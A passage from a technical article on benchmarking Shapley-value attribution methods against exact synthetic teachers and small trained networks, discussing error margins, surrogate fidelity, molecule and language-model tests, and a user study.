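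| Function and input | Attributions | Exact Shapley key | Alternative key |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 0) | 3/8 and −1/8 | Correct | Wrong (sufficiency) |
| x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | Wrong | Correct (sufficiency) |
| 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | Correct | Wrong (joint value) |
| 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 2 and 2 | Wrong | Correct (joint value) |

The exact Shapley key for OR uses the average output, and the key for the product uses the zero baseline. More sampling or a better-trained network would not resolve these disagreements, because every entry is exact. For small functions, a tester can compute several keys with little extra work and report a method's score against each.

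## What a good score says about trained models

When a method matches the exact Shapley values of a synthetic teacher for a chosen value function, its accuracy on a credit model or a language model depends on how closely that model resembles the teacher.

### The teachers compared

The table applies when the method and the answer key use the same value function. Sparse teachers have no separate row because they are polynomials or squared-exponential functions with many inactive features.

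| Teacher | Source of exact values | Value function | Features | Interaction order | What a failure proves | What a success proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Equal sharing or the diagonal integral | Zero baseline or interventional | Hundreds | Chosen by the tester | The method errs on terms of that order | Accuracy on similar terms |
| Squared-exponential | Recursion or integral | Neutral-factor or interventional | Thousands | All orders, weaker for wide bumps | The method errs on smooth products | Accuracy on sums of such products |
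| Tensor tree | Diagonal integral | Zero baseline | Dozens or more, if links are narrow | Up to all orders | The method errs on a low-rank function | Accuracy on functions of similar rank and grouping |
| Boolean function | Truth table | Interventional (same as observational) | 12 in the Würzburg data, 30 to 40 at most | Up to all orders | The method errs on that logical rule | Accuracy on that rule |
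| Hand-built network | Formula or enumeration | Depends on the key | A few, or thousands of pixels | Chosen by the builder | A fault in the method, settings or code | Correct handling of one behaviour |
| Network trained on synthetic data | Enumeration of the network | Observational or interventional | About 10 | Unknown in advance | The method errs on that network | Accuracy on similar networks |
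| Network trained on real data | Enumeration of the network | Any | Up to about 20 | Unknown in advance | The method errs on that network | Accuracy on similar small networks |

### Failure and success carry different weight

Claims about attribution methods are usually general. If a method is supposed to estimate Shapley values accurately for any model, failure on one model, even an artificial one, refutes that claim.

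A failure counts against a method only if it falls within the method's stated scope. In Lu and colleagues' interacting game, KernelSHAP had a relative error of 8.5 per cent after 512 samples. That refutes a claim that 512 samples always give an error below 1 per cent, but not the claim that KernelSHAP is exact when it uses every coalition.

Success on one test function doesn't show that a method will succeed on others. KernelSHAP's error of 10⁻¹⁴ on the linear game shows that the code works and that the method handles linear games, but the method did much worse when the players interacted.

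If a method passes on 100 randomly drawn polynomials, its failure rate on such polynomials is probably below 3 per cent, because a method with a 3 per cent failure rate would fail at least once in about 95 per cent of such tests. This bound applies only to the distribution the tester drew from, so it does not cover trained networks, which are not produced by drawing random coefficients.

A failure can also be unimportant in practice. A method that fails on 30-way interactions may work well on every model a bank uses, if those models contain mostly single-feature effects and pairwise interactions. The failure disproves the claim that the method works in general, but the bank still has to find out which interactions its models contain.

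### When the teacher and the method share a structure

Success is weaker evidence about trained models when the teacher has the form that the method assumes. Heidari and colleagues fitted tensor trees to sums of a few products, which a wide enough tensor tree can represent exactly. The test could still reveal problems with training, but it could not show what happens when the surrogate has the wrong form.

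Heidari and Rabusseau provide some evidence of how much shared structure helps. Their method, TN-SHAP-G, explains predictions about graphs, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The players are the atoms, and the surrogate is a tensor network with the same links as the molecule. Most of the models they explain are message-passing networks, which repeatedly update each atom using information from its neighbours, so the surrogate and the model follow the same links.

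They compared this surrogate with tensor trains, which arrange the atoms in a single chain. When both had about 4,100 parameters and ten model calls per atom, the matching surrogate's pairwise interactions had a correlation of 0.931 with the exact values, compared with 0.806 for the best chain.

The advantage shrinks for models such as graph transformers, in which information can pass directly between any two atoms, whether or not they are bonded. On one such model, the surrogate's R squared on unseen coalitions averaged 0.524, compared with more than 0.9 for message-passing networks.

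A surrogate is a good choice for users whose models share its structure. A benchmark is biased when its teachers match the surrogate better than users' models do. Testing every surrogate on every kind of teacher, including those built to suit other surrogates, would expose this bias. Lu and colleagues did this on a small scale with three games.

### Small networks trained on real tables

Datasets with eight to ten features have few enough feature subsets to enumerate, so they allow a direct test on trained networks. Heidari and colleagues trained networks on three public regression datasets: Diabetes (442 patients, ten features), Concrete (1,030 samples, eight features) and Energy (768 buildings, eight features). They fitted each surrogate to a neighbourhood of 100 similar inputs using about 250 calls to the network, then compared its attributions with Shapley values from full enumeration.

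The table gives the average cosine similarity over 89 Diabetes inputs. The first three rows come from the main experiment and the last two from a separate run in the appendix.

| Method | Calls per input | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TN-SHAP | None after fitting | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | 100 | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.085 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | 1,000 | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 |
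| KernelSHAP-IQ | 2,000 | 0.992 | 0.720 | 0.273 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | 10,000 | 0.992 | 0.679 | 0.225 |

By contrast, students of rank 6 or more had an R squared of at least 0.98 for both pairs and triples on the four-input synthetic teachers in the rank sweep. Those scores came from comparing TN-SHAP with itself, so they were also easier to achieve.

The last two rows show a problem with the reference values. A budget of 2,000 calls is enough to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions, so KernelSHAP-IQ should have been exact. A second estimator, based on random sampling, gave the same averages and standard deviations as KernelSHAP-IQ to every printed digit at both 2,000 and 10,000 calls. Two different estimators are unlikely to agree this closely unless both used every coalition, so both were probably exact for their own value function. They still scored only about 0.7 on pairs.

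This fits the first section's suggestion that the estimator and the reference fill in absent features differently. The scores also change between 2,000 and 10,000 calls, although both budgets cover every coalition. Perhaps each run drew new background rows to fill in absent features. Whatever the cause, the table can't show whether TN-SHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP-IQ. TN-SHAP's low scores on pairs and triples may have the same cause.

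The sizes of the errors help explain why the scores fall so steeply. Permutation sampling apparently returned zero for every triple, and it seems to have done the same for every pair at its smallest budget. In those cases, its mean squared error equals the average squared size of the true interactions. The size given below for single features is a rough estimate from the cosine similarity and the error.

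| | Typical true size | Typical TN-SHAP error |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | About 0.2 | 0.022 |
| Pairs | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Triples | 0.012 | 0.014 |

TN-SHAP's error hardly changes from row to row, while the true values become much smaller. For triples, the error is larger than the true values. The scores also vary widely between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for triples, so the similarity must have been negative for some inputs.

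The small interactions also mean the network is close to additive on this dataset, which makes the single-feature test easy. A plain tensor network without a learned feature map scored 0.996 on single features. A linear regression might have done nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Results in the same appendix cast doubt on whether the feature map helps with interactions. The plain network scored 0.71 on pairs and a learned map with one output per feature scored 0.667, although Heidari and colleagues write that this map greatly improves pairs and triples. A map with four outputs did better, at 0.789 for pairs and 0.303 for triples, but with eight outputs the scores fell to 0.663 and 0.212.

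### How large a gap makes a ranking safe

Where enumeration is impossible, a bound on the surrogate's error could replace it. If the surrogate is within ε of the teacher on every coalition, each of its Shapley values is within 2ε of the true one, by the argument in the first section. Two features could then swap places in the ranking only if their true values differ by at most 4ε, since one estimate can be too low by 2ε and the other too high by 2ε.

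That margin is larger than necessary, because the two errors can't both reach their limits in opposite directions. Subtracting the Shapley formula for feature 2 from the formula for feature 1 gives

φ₁ − φ₂ = Σ s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)! × [v(S ∪ {1}) − v(S ∪ {2})],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out both features. The weights add up to 1, and each bracket contains two coalition values, so the difference is off by at most 2ε. A signed ranking of two features is therefore safe once their gap exceeds 2ε.

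With two features, the formula reduces to φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}). The other two coalition values raise or lower both attributions equally, so errors in them can't affect the ranking.

Ranking by absolute value needs a slightly larger gap. If one feature's Shapley value is positive and the other's is negative, the comparison depends on φ₁ + φ₂, where fewer of the errors cancel. Adding up the absolute weights shows that the error in this sum is at most just under 3ε. A top-k list by absolute value is therefore certain to be correct if the absolute values of the features ranked k and k + 1 differ by at least 3ε.

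The margins also apply to the estimated values, which are the only ones a user has. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the surrogate gives three features 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26. The first feature definitely ranks above the other two, because the gap of 0.03 exceeds 0.02. The order of the second and third is uncertain, because their gap is only 0.01.

For an interaction among k features, Heidari and Rabusseau give a limit of 2ᵏε, which is 4ε for a pair and 8ε for a triple. True interactions are often smaller in larger groups, as they were on Diabetes, so a surrogate that is good enough for single features may be useless for triples.

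### Why R squared doesn't supply the margin

A surrogate can have a high R squared and still have a very large ε. For example, a teacher might have 50 features, each present (1) or absent (0). Thirty of them add 1 each to the output. The other twenty together add 100 if all of them are present and nothing otherwise. A surrogate that ignores those twenty is wrong by 100 whenever they are all present.

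If each feature is present with probability ½, that happens in about one coalition in a million. The surrogate's mean squared error is 100²/2²⁰, or about 0.0095, and the variance of the output is about 7.5, so R squared is 0.999. Yet the surrogate gives all twenty ignored features a Shapley value of zero, when the correct value for each is 5, five times as large as any other feature's.

A test set of 1,000 such coalitions would almost certainly contain no example of the error, so the measured R squared would be exactly 1. Evaluating the full coalition would reveal the error, because the teacher gives 130 for it and the surrogate gives 30.

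The mismatch comes from how the test chooses coalitions. The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every coalition size, from 0 to n − 1. With 50 features, random coalitions have between 15 and 35 members more than 99 per cent of the time, but 58 per cent of the Shapley weight lies outside that range. Choosing a size at random first, then a random coalition of that size, largely removes the mismatch. With twenty features, all of them would then be present in one coalition in 21.

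Heidari and Rabusseau use this kind of sampling and always include the empty and full coalitions. Heidari and colleagues use R squared on similar inputs to judge how well their surrogates fit trained networks. Their random training points differ from real inputs by about a tenth of each feature's standard deviation, whereas a coalition can change half the features completely. They also train on inputs that move the other features towards their absent state. This should help, but a good local R squared doesn't show that it has. Diabetes has only 1,024 coalitions, so they could have measured ε directly there.

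A tester who can't bound the surrogate's worst-case error can estimate its average error instead. The tester adds the features in random orders and, for each feature, records the absolute error between the surrogate and the teacher just before and just after that feature is added. The sum of the two average errors is an upper limit on the error in that feature's Shapley value, apart from sampling error. This method requires new teacher calls, but it weights errors the same way the Shapley formula does.

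### Fidelity and attribution accuracy on molecules

Heidari and Rabusseau recommend R squared on unseen coalitions as a practical guide to attribution accuracy. They compared the two on graphs with at most 20 nodes by enumerating every coalition. R squared and attribution accuracy rose together during training, for single atoms and for pairs.

That correlation is partly inevitable, because each point in the comparison is one graph at one stage of training, and a surrogate that has barely started training will have both a low R squared and poor attributions. Users usually need to judge finished surrogates. The paper's other experiments on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, give less clear-cut results.

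| Model and rule for absent atoms | Molecules | R squared | Cosine, single atoms | Cosine, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-passing, average features | 30 | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
| Message-passing, zeros | 30 | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.878 |
| Message-passing, ones | 30 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.719 |
| Message-passing, average features, up to 14 atoms | 15 | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.991 |
| Message-passing, atoms deleted, up to 14 atoms | 15 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.886 |
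| Graph transformer | 6 | 0.524 | 0.915 | Not reported |

Among the first three rows, the surrogates with the highest R squared have the worst scores for pairs. Setting absent atoms' features to 1 makes the output vary about 30 times as much between coalitions as replacing them with averages does. R squared measures error relative to this variation, so an R squared of 0.991 corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.6, while the 0.953 in the first row corresponds to roughly 0.04. The fourth and fifth rows have almost identical R squared, but their scores for pairs differ by 0.1.

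R squared was a better guide to the accuracy of single-atom attributions, whose cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 for all the message-passing networks. Heidari and Rabusseau acknowledge that interactions can be inaccurate even when R squared is high.

The choice of training coalitions strongly affects the scores for interactions. In an experiment on 20 molecules, the cosine similarity for triples rose from 0.477 to 0.905 when the training set included coalitions that differed only in a particular group of three atoms. The average training set also grew from 156 coalitions to 282. The same larger number of random coalitions gave a similarity of 0.752, so the extra data probably account for more of the gain than the choice of coalitions does.

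Exact values are unavailable for the largest graphs in the study, which represent proteins and have up to 620 nodes. For these graphs, the surrogate groups the nodes into 12 to 18 regions. R squared stayed above 0.8, and the attributions added up to the correct total to within about 10⁻⁵, though a correct total is only a weak check. If the surrogate is linear in each region's inputs, as tensor networks normally are, it can't represent interactions between two nodes in the same region. With 620 nodes in 12 regions, regions average about 50 nodes, so the surrogate would miss many possible interactions.

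### Transformers and language models

The graph transformer in the last row had four layers, and its results come from only six molecules. Its cosine similarity rose from 0.801 to 0.915 after Heidari and Rabusseau tuned the surrogate. Even then, the average R squared was 0.524, far below the 0.90 they require before displaying an explanation of a transformer's prediction.

For language models, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) limits exact tests. Fumagalli and colleagues' test used 14 tokens, and even the 20-node limit in the graph experiments allows only about a million coalitions. A 100-token passage has about 10³⁰, so these tests provide little evidence of how well a method works on ordinary documents.

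Treating each sentence as one feature would make exact Shapley values feasible for longer texts, because a ten-sentence passage has only 1,024 coalitions, whatever its length in tokens. The values would then describe whole sentences, so the test would not cover interactions between words within a sentence.

### When repeated runs disagree

Exact tests on small models also don't measure how stable an explanation will be when users estimate it from a sample. If several features have similar attributions, a method can have a small average error on a benchmark and still rank different features highest on each run, as in Hwang and colleagues' example of a refused loan.

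This variation can come from the background rows as well as from the number of coalitions. In Hwang and colleagues' credit experiment, the budget for each explanation equalled the total number of coalitions. If the estimator didn't repeat any, the remaining variation came from the 100 background rows. An average over 100 random rows has a standard error of one tenth of the output's standard deviation across those rows, which may be larger than the gap between two features' attributions.

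A synthetic teacher with a zero baseline has no background rows, so it can't reveal this problem. An interventional test can reveal it if the tester computes the exact values from the full distribution and gives the method a new sample of rows on each run. Reporting how often the top-k list changes between runs would be more informative than reporting the average error alone.

### Accurate attributions and human decisions

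A method can also compute its chosen Shapley values accurately without helping the people who use them, as in the case-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. The researchers used eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in absent features. The models were logistic regression and a tree ensemble, and the data were four public datasets and one private set of financial transactions.

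They trained the same kind of fast approximator to produce all eight versions so that differences between algorithms wouldn't affect the comparison. They checked it against KernelSHAP runs with many samples, using each version's value function. With a zero baseline, the approximator's top three features matched the reference list 90 per cent of the time on average. The reference values were estimates, so this test is less strict than one with exact values.

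The 37 participants then judged whether cases were risky, with or without an explanation, and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They also rated each explanation as confusing or clear. Each participant saw several conditions in random order without knowing which version was in use. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of attributions and a short written explanation, in the same layout for every version.

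The explanations raised reviewers' confidence without improving their performance, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a model's output.

The standard benchmark metrics also failed to reliably predict how clear reviewers found an explanation or how much it helped with decisions. These metrics included sparsity, which measures how concentrated the attribution is on a few features, and a test that removed features in order of importance and measured how quickly the model became uncertain.

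The study can't rule out a small benefit. The 3,735 reviews would come to about 415 per condition if spread evenly over eight versions and a control. If reviewers were right 80 per cent of the time, a simple comparison of two conditions could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. The statistical model adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience, though, which should make smaller differences easier to detect.
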